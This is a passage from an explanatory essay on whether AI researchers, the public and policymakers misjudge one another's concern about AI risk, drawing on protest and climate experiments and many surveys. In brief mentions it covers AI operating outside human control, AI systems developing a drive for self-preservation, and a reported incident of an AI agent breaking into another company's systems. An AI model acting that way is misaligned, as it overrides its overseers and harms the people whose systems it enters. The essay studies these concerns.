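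A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and to estimate what share of the other participants in the study planned to. About 17% planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a randomly chosen two thirds of the students. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students who had gone.

The figure led students who had guessed too low to raise their estimate of the share of participants who would actually march by about 4.5 percentage points on average, and those who had guessed too high to lower theirs by about 9.5 points. The table converts the published percentages of students who marched into numbers of people.

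| Guess of how many planned to march | Marched without seeing the true figure | Marched after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 | 8 of 585 |
| Too high | 1 of 113 | 18 of 248 |

Turnout fell from 3.5% to 1.4% among students who learned that more people planned to march than they had thought, and rose from 0.9% to 7.3% among those who learned that fewer did.

The result depends on 37 marchers. The fall in the first row is only marginally significant, so the evidence that good news about turnout kept people at home is weaker than the evidence that bad news brought them out. But in both groups, participation moved in the opposite direction to the news, which is the reverse of what would happen if students copied one another. Cantoni and colleagues also found that the students would admit to sensitive opinions in a survey, even support for Hong Kong independence, though not support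 for violence.

One explanation is free riding, where a person enjoys the results of a joint effort and leaves the work to others. The model of the staff protest left this out. Suppose that Lena gains *B* if a launch at her company is cancelled, whoever objected to it. If her objection raises the chance of that by *d*, and objecting costs her *k*, she should object if

*Bd* > *k*

Both *d* and *k* depend on how many colleagues she expects to object. Suppose *B* is 100 and the managers will give in to about ten people. If she expects roughly nine others to object, her objection might add 10 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth 10 to her. If the expected harm to her from annoying the managers is 6, she objects. Now she learns that 30 colleagues will object. The managers can hardly punish them all, so the expected harm falls to 2. But the protest will almost certainly succeed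 without her, so she adds perhaps one percentage point, worth 1, and she keeps quiet.

Safety in numbers outweighs the temptation to free ride if a larger crowd makes joining safe enough. Suppose the managers would dismiss ten objectors but couldn't dismiss 30, so that what Lena stands to lose by joining falls from 30 to 0.5. She would then keep quiet if the protest were small and join if it were large. So people tend to free ride when taking part is already fairly safe and the crowd looks big enough without them, and they tend to join a larger crowd when its size protects them from a danger that a small one would face.

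Cantoni and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect results like theirs in long-running movements and in places that protect some basic rights, as Hong Kong then did. In a single confrontation that will either topple a dictator or crush a movement, they think people may be more willing to join when others do. Leipzig in 1989 was much closer to the second case.

They also found signs of two other motives. The students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown, so a larger turnout didn't necessarily make them feel safer. A small march also gives a committed student a better chance to show her commitment. The students who marched after learning that fewer others would go had friends with more extreme political views than other marchers did.

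The study doesn't test what happens when pluralistic ignorance ends, because these students as a group had not misjudged one another. Their average guess was about 16%, very close to the truth, though some students guessed too high and others too low.

### Willingness to pay for the climate

People mostly underestimate others' willingness to act on climate change. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. The survey found that 69% of people would give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but that people on average thought only 43% of others would. The gap ranged from about 12 percentage points in Thailand to about 44 in Guinea.

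This looks like pluralistic ignorance on a global scale. A study by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2026, gives two reasons to doubt that campaigners could end it simply by publishing the true figure. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes the study's five surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States.

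In one survey, 37% of participants said they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF. When the researchers gave them the chance, 4% did. Participants guessed that 34% of the others had said yes, a slight underestimate, and that 23% had donated, a large overestimate.

Across a range of policies and habits, participants guessed too low when the true share was large and too high when it was small. Tiede and his colleagues think this happens because people are bad at estimating things about large groups and so give answers nearer the middle. If so, part of the worldwide gap may not come from people hiding their views, because a person with little idea of the answer will tend to guess well below 69%. The Saudi misperception is harder to explain this way, since it nearly vanished among men who talked about the subject.

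Anyone looking for hidden concern could allow for this habit by also asking about something nobody has a reason to hide. If 70% of a laboratory's staff worry about AI and 70% cycle to work, and people estimate both figures at 50%, their error about worry isn't evidence that worried staff are keeping quiet. If they estimate the cycling figure correctly and underestimate only the worry, silence is a better explanation.

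The other reason for doubt is that correcting the error didn't make people give more. In two of the surveys, Tiede and his colleagues told some participants that 68% of people were willing to contribute, told others that 4% had actually donated, and told a third group nothing. People who heard the first figure said they were more willing to give, but neither figure had a clear effect on donations.

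Asking for 1% of household income on the spot is a demanding test. Tiede told Milligan that more people might give if they had more time and could choose the cause. Madalina Vlasceanu, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, said that people may need to hear about the norm repeatedly or experience it themselves, and that behaviour others can see, such as protesting, might spread more easily than private donations. Powdthavee and Geiger say that the wider evidence on correcting such misperceptions is mixed, and that corrections tend to work best when the misperception is large.

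An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. After learning that just 4% donated, people who give only if others do should give less, while people who had been leaving it to others should give more. For much the same reason, Cantoni and colleagues had to analyse students who guessed too high separately from those who guessed too low.

### What decides whether people act

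When people learn that others share their concern, whether they act depends above all on what was holding them back. Most of the Saudi husbands already approved of women working, and many seem to have feared that others would think less of them. They learned from the chart that this fear was exaggerated. Tiede and his colleagues asked people for money. Approval from others made it easier to say yes, but doing so would still have meant giving up 1% of their income, however many people shared their concern.

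The effect of correcting beliefs about others also depends on whether one person's action is worth more or less when others act too. A Saudi couple could benefit from the wife's job even if no other couple did the same. News that a colleague will speak up gives Maya and Tom a reason to speak, but it can give Lena a reason to leave the matter to the others. News that people are *worried* may have a different effect from news that they are *acting*, because a free rider learns from it that there is support but not that others are already doing the work.

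People also need a way to act on what they learn. The Saudi men could sign up for the job service a few minutes after they saw the chart. The soap opera in Quialana gave its audience a better idea of the problem but no obvious next step.

If surveys show that AI researchers underestimate how many colleagues share their concern, telling them the true figure should help most with actions that one person can take alone but colleagues might frown on, such as raising a doubt in a seminar. It should help less when acting means giving up a salary. It could make people more or less likely to sign an open letter, since a long list of names may reassure one person and convince another that her signature isn't needed. The organisers could appeal to both by saying how many signatures they have and how many more they need.

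## Surveys: whether AI researchers misjudge their colleagues' concern

In May and June 2022, a team based largely at New York University asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language and produced today's chatbots, two questions much like Prentice and Miller's. The survey, described in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), presented 32 contentious statements about the field. Respondents said whether they agreed or disagreed with each one, with no neutral option, and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. The team defined colleagues as everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them, about 5%, completed the survey.

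If many researchers were hiding a worry that they wrongly thought was rare, the average guess should have been well below the share who actually agreed.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
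| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| NLP research will have a good effect on the world | 71% | 87% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |

Researchers were split over whether AGI deserved their attention, and roughly a third thought an AI catastrophe plausible. On both questions, the average guess about colleagues' views was within two percentage points of the actual figure.

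### Guessing towards the middle

Researchers did misjudge one another on other subjects. They thought nearly half their colleagues believed scaling could solve almost everything, when only about one in six did. They also underestimated how many expected AI to transform society, which might look like a hidden belief in the technology's power.

But their guesses were generally too low when nearly everyone agreed with a statement and too high when few people did. Tiede and his colleagues found the same habit in guesses about climate action, and Michael and colleagues suggest it as one explanation for their own results. A straight line fitted to all 32 pairs of figures shows how strong the habit was:

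average guess ≈ 25 + 0.44 × actual agreement

When 73% of researchers agree with something, the line predicts a guess of about 57%. This matches their guess about revolutionary change, which can therefore be explained without supposing that anyone hid a belief in it. When 36% agree, the line predicts about 41%, slightly above the 37% they guessed for catastrophe. Their guess about AGI as a priority was about 5 points above the line. Neither difference means much, because the line misses the typical item by about 6 points.

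Among the statements about risk, the one on regulation comes closest to being a hidden view. Researchers guessed 35%, 8 points below the 43% that the line predicts, but they missed by more than that on several technical subjects that nobody would be afraid to discuss.

Scaling is a clearer case of misjudgement, because the average guess was about 14 points above the line even after allowing for the habit. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of ever larger models had given a false impression of what most researchers thought. So researchers could badly misread their field when a few people dominated the conversation. Because this kind of survey could detect such errors, the accurate guesses about catastrophe are more informative.

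### What an accurate average can hide

Suppose that 55% of researchers guess that 10% of their colleagues think a catastrophe is plausible, while the other 45% guess 70%. The average guess is 37%, almost exactly right, but every researcher is off by more than 25 points. Those who guess 10% might keep quiet for fear of standing out.

Something like this happened with regulation. The average guess was only 6 points too low, but 31% of respondents thought that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues supported it. The rest must have guessed about 46% on average, which was a little too high. (People chose one of five ranges, such as 20–40%, and the team counted each answer as the middle of its range, so all these averages are approximate.)

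The worried researchers' guesses matter most for the fire alarm argument. If they guessed low and the unworried guessed high, the errors could cancel out in the average and hide a silent minority of worried researchers who each felt more alone than they were. The published averages don't separate the two groups. However, if the false consensus effect that Lee Ross found among Stanford students also applied here, the worried researchers guessed higher than the unworried ones. Their average guess was then above 37%, and they slightly overestimated how many colleagues shared their concern.

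Guesses could also match answers if worried researchers played down their worry on the questionnaire, just as they did at conferences. Colleagues who had seen them only at conferences would then predict the understated answers correctly, and the survey would show no error. Michael and colleagues regard the answers as something between honest belief and signalling. A list of statements like the one Bursztyn and colleagues used to check the Saudi husbands' answers could test whether researchers understate their worry.

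The respondents were also not a random sample of the field. People living in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, while those in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Nearly three quarters of respondents worked in universities, and most followed the field on Twitter. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The true share who thought a catastrophe plausible would be below 36% if worried people were more likely to take part, and above it if they were less likely to, so the community may have overestimated or underestimated its own concern.

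The survey also took place a few months before the release of ChatGPT. It is good evidence about one branch of AI at that time, but researchers' opinions and their guesses about one another's opinions may have changed in the several years since.

### Safety researchers guessing about one another

People who work on AI risk have less reason than most to hide concern from colleagues, but they still misjudge how concerned their colleagues are. Whether they guess too high or too low seems to depend on who is guessing.

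In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. He received 44 replies (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). The average answer was about 30% for the first question and 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

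Before publishing these figures, Bensinger invited readers to guess them in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021). One reader, who put the risk in the first question at about 4%, guessed that the average answer would be 14% and the median 6%. Another guessed the average for each organisation, and the table gives his guesses for the second question.

| Organisation | Guess | Average answer |
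|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15% | 21% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 11% | 27% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 18% | 39% |
| Open Philanthropy | 8% | 35% |
| MIRI | 60% | 80% |

Every guess was too low. The reader concluded that he had been systematically wrong, probably because he was relatively optimistic himself.

Bensinger, who was far more pessimistic, had instead overestimated other researchers' concern. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to an outcome close to the one in his first survey question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents (58%) who named one of those organisations gave a probability above 10%. He thought that opinion in the field had probably shifted since 2017, but he also now doubted his original claim.

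The optimists underestimated their colleagues' concern and the pessimist overestimated it. This looks more like the false consensus effect than pluralistic ignorance. But these are only three people who chose to make predictions, and some of the averages in the table come from a handful of replies (only five respondents said they worked at MIRI). Pessimists may also have been more willing to answer a colleague of Yudkowsky's, in which case the optimists' guesses were more accurate than they look.

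In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), ran a survey closer to the NLP team's design. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Participants rated statements beginning "I think", then the same statements reworded as claims about what the community believes.

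Respondents were very good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising. But most did not expect AGI within five years and wrongly thought that the community as a whole did. They also wrongly thought that their colleagues considered safety research incompatible with work on making AI more capable. In both cases, they overestimated how alarmed or uncompromising their colleagues were.

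AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* adds results from about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the research on AI risk. They predicted that fellow members would rate AI risk and other threats to humanity's survival as the most promising causes, but members actually preferred global health and animal welfare. On a five-point scale, the average prediction for AI risk and similar causes was 4.43, while the average rating was 3.84. AE Studio suspects that members inferred the movement's opinions from the priorities of its biggest funders.

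Here, the people likely to feel out of step were those who thought AI risk mattered *less* than the movement seemed to think. The company recruited participants, who may not be typical, through posts on two online forums. Still, effective altruism's funders and NLP's scaling enthusiasts seem to have had a similar effect, since people in both groups overestimated support for the opinion they met most often. Whether a group overestimates or underestimates its members' concern about AI may therefore depend on which members speak most.

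### How much concern there is to hide

Surveys that ask researchers only about their own views can still show how much private concern an alarm might bring out, though their results at first seem hard to reconcile.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and academics and engineers mostly agreed too. Yet 43% thought that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought AGI was too far off to worry about. At least 21% must therefore have thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that these risks were generally overstated.

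O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked researchers to write down what worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of those who answered named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Overall, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

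The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organisation where Katja Grace leads the work. In its 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half put it at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

| Survey | What researchers considered | Answer |
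|---|---|---|
| Field | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| Field | Whether catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% agreed |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The chance of extinction or similar | Half said 5% or more |
| Michael and colleagues | Whether a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible | 36% agreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | The one thing that most worries them | 3% named existential risk |

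One person could give all these answers without contradicting herself. Suppose Elena thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and is nearly certain that it will fill elections with misinformation. She would tell Field that researchers should be concerned. She might add that catastrophic risks are overstated, because the pessimists she hears put the chance at 50%. She would write 5% in the AI Impacts survey and misinformation in the London survey. Whether she called a catastrophe plausible would depend on what she meant by the word. One reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary one of the NLP survey's organisers posted online, noted that some people call anything above 1% plausible, while others use the word for anything that isn't completely impossible.

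The 78% and 3% figures don't measure how many researchers are worried. Field's statement sets a low bar, because respondents need only agree that somebody ought to be concerned. The London question asks only for a person's greatest worry, a very high bar that leaves out anyone who takes existential risk seriously but worries more about something else. O'Donovan and colleagues also sorted related fears into separate categories. Alignment and control made up 4.0% of responses, and advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment each made up less. Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since some responses fell into more than one category.

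Some researchers object to the survey questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey. He declined after reading the questions, objecting that many took the viewpoint of people who expect doom. O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it had people think aloud while answering draft questions, and that it words some questions in several ways because wording affects the answers.

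If people who distrust a survey refuse to take it, the respondents will be more worried than AI researchers as a whole. All of these surveys could have this problem, because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and the London team's response rate was even lower.

### Concern, optimism and unfamiliarity

Some of what looks like concealment may come from people who are both worried and hopeful. In the NLP survey, 23% of respondents thought both that the field would do good in future and that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A researcher who holds both views might speak warmly about her work at every conference. Her colleagues could then assume she has no worries, and she could make the same mistake about them, even if all of them were sincere.

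Other researchers may know little about the arguments. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term, which refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out. Either way, someone who has never encountered an argument isn't hiding her agreement with it, so she would have no hidden agreement to reveal if an alarm made worry respectable.

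Field also found that opinions clustered. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off a badly behaved system. People who expected AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. One would expect this pattern if researchers disagreed about how AI will work. If the unconcerned were mostly hiding their fears, their technical opinions would not have to match their professed calm so closely, though people can also adopt technical opinions that suit an attitude they already hold.

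### How far the surveys support the premise

AI researchers have some concern that an alarm could reveal, but most of it is moderate. Many give catastrophe a small chance and want somebody to work on it, but very few call it their greatest worry. In the one branch of AI where researchers guessed one another's views on catastrophe, their average guess was right. The surveys therefore give little support to the idea that AI researchers in general are worried and wrongly believe they are alone. They don't rule it out for particular laboratories, junior researchers or people who have changed their minds since 2022.

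Researchers who judge their colleagues' views correctly can also have good reason to keep quiet. Suppose three randomly chosen NLP researchers review a paper that assumes an AI catastrophe is plausible. If 36% of the field accepts that assumption, there is a 95% chance that at least one reviewer rejects it. An author who leaves the assumption out for that reason understands her field, and publicizing the survey's results would only confirm her concern about reviewers.

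However, none of these surveys measure *q*, which in the rule for leaving a room is the chance that others would approve. A colleague can accept a reaction without sharing the belief behind it, so a researcher may know that only a third of her colleagues think catastrophe plausible and still misjudge how many would think less of her for raising it.

Of these surveys' results, Field's 78% comes closest to measuring approval, because it counts people who think researchers ought to be concerned, including some who think the danger is overstated. Field did not report what participants thought others would say. If researchers guessed that only 40% of their colleagues would agree, their habit of guessing towards the middle could not explain most of the error, since the line from the NLP survey predicts a guess of about 59%. They would then be underestimating how much permission they already had,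 despite having judged correctly how many people shared their fear.

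## Surveys: what the public and policymakers think others believe about AI

NLP researchers may have judged their colleagues' fears correctly because they meet at conferences and read one another's papers. Voters and officials have much less evidence of one another's views, so they could misjudge them even if researchers don't. Testing this requires asking people both what they believe and what they think others believe, as Prentice and Miller did. Pollsters have often asked the first question but hardly ever the second.

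### Unease, regulation and catastrophe

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a poll of 1,330 American adults. Of these, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, 17% expected a positive effect, and 32% expected good and bad effects in equal measure. Most respondents (65%) thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans.

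People can want regulation without being pessimistic. Of the roughly 90 people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little, though with so few people that figure could be off by ten points. People can also be pessimistic without fearing a catastrophe. Only 14% expected AI to be good for household utility costs, and 41% of people with jobs were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 5,600 US adults in early 2025 how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society. Someone who worried only about her job could have truthfully said that she worried a lot.

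The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by an organisation that favours stricter regulation, came closer to the subject of catastrophe. Of those polled, 84% agreed that Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But people can support precautions against a risk they consider unlikely, so these answers don't show how many voters think losing control is likely.

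The prospect of extinction also seems to move people less than nearer dangers do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers partly attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty in imagining exponential growth. If they are right, many people have little fear of catastrophe to hide, and an alarm that only made it acceptable to voice such fear would not move them.

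### How wording and sponsors change the figures

The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, and support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative.

| What voters chose between | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
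| Banning a local data centre, or allowing it with no AI-specific rules | 57% for the ban |
| Banning the same data centre, or allowing it with safeguards | 38% for the ban |

Many voters seem to regard a ban as their second choice. Someone who prefers standards but would rather have a ban than no regulation picks the ban when those are the only two options, and rejects it when standards are available. Supporters of a ban could quote the 63% as evidence that the public agrees with them, and opponents could quote the 21%.

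A sponsor also decides how to describe the options. The institute's standards option included measures to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, which few people would oppose. The institute says it attached counterarguments to its main questions, but it also chose them. In the Annenberg poll, people could say the current amount of regulation was about right, and 26% did. Someone with that opinion would have had trouble expressing it if asked to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation.

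Still, polls find majority support for regulation no matter who pays for them. Across eight wordings, the institute found that 59% to 78% of voters supported federal oversight, and Annenberg's 65% falls within that range. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a survey of more than 1,600 adults, also reports overwhelming support in both parties.

People agree much less about how regulation should affect America's position in the world. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, and they split 51% to 49%. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 43% of Americans think it extremely or very important that their country lead the world in developing AI, and 22% think it is not too important or not important at all. A politician can therefore know that voters want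 regulation and still be unsure whether they would accept rules that slowed American companies.

Campaigners also choose which polls to repeat. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, lists selected poll results from August 2023 alongside others from March 2026. People who rely on such lists could get a distorted picture of what others think, even if every figure is correct.

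### Whether people misjudge one another's attitudes

The closest equivalent of Prentice and Miller's research for public attitudes to AI is *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI*, published in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology* in June 2026. It combines an online survey of 309 people with three laboratory experiments on 261, 247 and 253 people. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI. This made them less willing to adopt it themselves, and the effects were medium-sized.

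Participants underestimated how much others liked AI. If people mostly hid their worry about AI, participants should have overestimated how much others liked it, because the people around them would have seemed calm. So people who like AI may be the ones keeping quiet, perhaps because they expect colleagues to think them lazy for using it. Another possible explanation is that most participants liked AI but guessed towards the middle when estimating others' views, as the NLP researchers did.

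However, people may like AI enough to use it without thinking it is safe. In the Annenberg poll, 67% of people had used AI at least a few times in the past month, but only 17% thought it would be good for the country. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, also stresses that attitudes vary widely between applications.

People could therefore underestimate both enthusiasm and fear. Suppose 70% of the staff in an office find AI useful, 70% think it could cause a catastrophe, and everyone guesses 50% for both. An experimenter who asked only about usefulness would conclude that the staff think their colleagues are more negative about AI than they are, and would miss that the staff also underestimate how many of their colleagues fear a catastrophe.

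The effect on adoption appeared to come partly from a change in how risky participants thought AI was. We would expect this if people treat other people's attitudes as evidence, like the woman who saw smoke and took her companions' calm as a sign that there was no fire. If so, misreading a norm can change what people believe about AI's dangers as well as what they dare to do, and correcting the misreading would work partly by changing those beliefs.

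No published study appears to have asked members of the public to estimate how many others fear an AI catastrophe or want more regulation. People underestimate one another's willingness to act on climate change, but this is weak evidence that they also underestimate concern about AI. In the only such error about AI that researchers have measured, people overestimated how negative others were.

Pollsters could easily fill this gap. Annenberg, for example, could ask people to guess what share of Americans think the government has done too little. If the public guesses towards the middle as much as the NLP researchers did, the average guess should be about 54% when the true figure is 65%. A much lower average would suggest that something besides guessing towards the middle was making people underestimate the size of the majority.

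### What politicians think voters want

A politician who privately worries about AI might say nothing because she thinks her voters don't care. Research on other subjects shows that politicians can badly misjudge their constituents' views. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 politicians what their constituents thought about nine issues. In both 2012 and 2014, state politicians from both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were on these issues. The pattern held across states, districts and methods of measurement. Republicans accounted for much of the error, and their estimates differed from Democrats' even for the same district.

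Broockman and Skovron think the error may come from who contacts politicians. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators in those years, above all Republican legislators. If 60% of a district supports a policy but its opponents are three times as likely to write in, only a third of the letters will support it. A politician who treats those letters as a fair sample will think most voters oppose the policy.

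Politicians may also assume that voters share their own opinions. PoliticsHome, a British political news site, describes research in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in which politicians who totally agreed with a policy gave much higher estimates of public support for it.

If politicians judge public opinion by the letters they receive, the direction of their error on AI will depend on whether they hear more from worried parents and campaigners or from technology companies. If they assume voters share their own opinions, worried politicians will overestimate voters' worry, so they are unlikely to keep quiet for fear of being alone. Unworried politicians will underestimate it, but they have no concern to reveal.

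Politicians and voters think about AI differently, so either group could misjudge the other by projecting its own views. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, and found systematic differences in how the two groups thought AI would affect firms, consumers and workers. The survey compared each group's own beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the politicians knew about these differences.

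Nobody appears to have measured what politicians think their voters believe about AI. The claim that they underestimate voters' concern is therefore inferred from other subjects, and it isn't clear that Broockman and Skovron's result applies to AI. A politician who exaggerates how conservative her district is might assume that it dislikes all regulation, including regulation of AI. But majorities of both parties want more AI regulation, so she might not think of it as a liberal cause. Staff who brief politicians could also mislead them. Mildenberger and Tingley have studied what legislative staff think others believe, though about climate change rather than AI.

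A politician can also understand her voters well and still have good reason to say little. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign an online petition about the economic effects, but only about 3% signed one when given the chance. As with the people who said they would donate to WWF, far more expressed support than acted on it, even though signing was free and took little time.

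Battiston and colleagues also had some participants read an invented political statement about automation and AI. A pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic or balanced one made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Talking about AI also seemed to reduce polarisation, because people's views shifted most when they read a statement that contradicted them. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why parties, which look for issues that divide voters, haven't talked about AI more. A politician who keeps quiet for this reason already knows that voters share her concern, but needs them to care enough to vote or campaign on it.

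### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of officials' own views can at least show how much unspoken concern there might be. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
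|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

ChatGPT's release was among the most public events in AI up to that point, and officials became both more pessimistic about AI and more eager to regulate it. This fits the idea that alarms change people's beliefs by giving them new evidence better than the idea that alarms give people permission to act on beliefs they already hold. If ChatGPT had only made it respectable to worry, officials' expectations should have stayed much the same. But other events that year could also have changed their expectations, and some officials may have become more willing to admit to pessimism they already felt.

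Over half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. British politicians seem to have felt similarly. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll, 44% of members of Parliament were optimistic about AI, but only 23% thought they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Officials who don't think they understand AI may keep quiet about it even if they know that everyone around them is worried.

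Hatz and colleagues' main findings don't cover what officials thought their colleagues or voters believed, so we can't tell from the survey whether the Republicans who favoured regulation in 2023 knew they had become a majority in their party.

### National security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

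The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. So even among these practitioners, someone who thinks humans could lose control of AI doesn't necessarily expect mass death.

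The respondents are probably more worried about AI than their profession as a whole, because the institute recruited them through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. They also answered before much of the year's bad news. Mauro (2026) notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

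The survey came close to asking respondents about their peers with an open question on the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Respondents agreed almost unanimously that the community underestimates how fast AI is progressing, yet most of them belong to it. If they were typical members, most of the community would expect rapid progress and nearly all of it would wrongly think the others didn't, which would be pluralistic ignorance. But given how the institute recruited them, respondents may be right that their colleagues are less alert to AI progress than they are.

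The question can't settle this because respondents only had to name a shortcoming, not estimate what share of their colleagues held any particular view. They also disagreed about whether the community was too fearful or not fearful enough. One complained that the community's leaders focused so much on risk that they were holding back innovation.

Officials who hear only summaries of the survey could think their colleagues are more worried about AI than they said they were. According to the report's foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions, and 61% of those, about 34 people, put the risk that high. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but half of them put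 the chance at 33% or less.

A better survey would ask practitioners to predict one another's answers, and would recruit some who don't work on AI. If it found that officials underestimated their colleagues' concern, publishing the results might encourage some of them to speak up. But respondents to the 2026 survey said that no institution had a procedure for acting on a warning that humans were losing control of AI, so officials could discover that they all shared the worry and still not know whose job it was to respond.

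## Case evidence: silence and open letters inside AI developers

Unlike the national security practitioners, who could answer in confidence, employees of AI companies usually have to raise worries where managers and colleagues can identify them. Several episodes since 2024 have shown what kept some employees from speaking up.

### Two theories of keeping quiet

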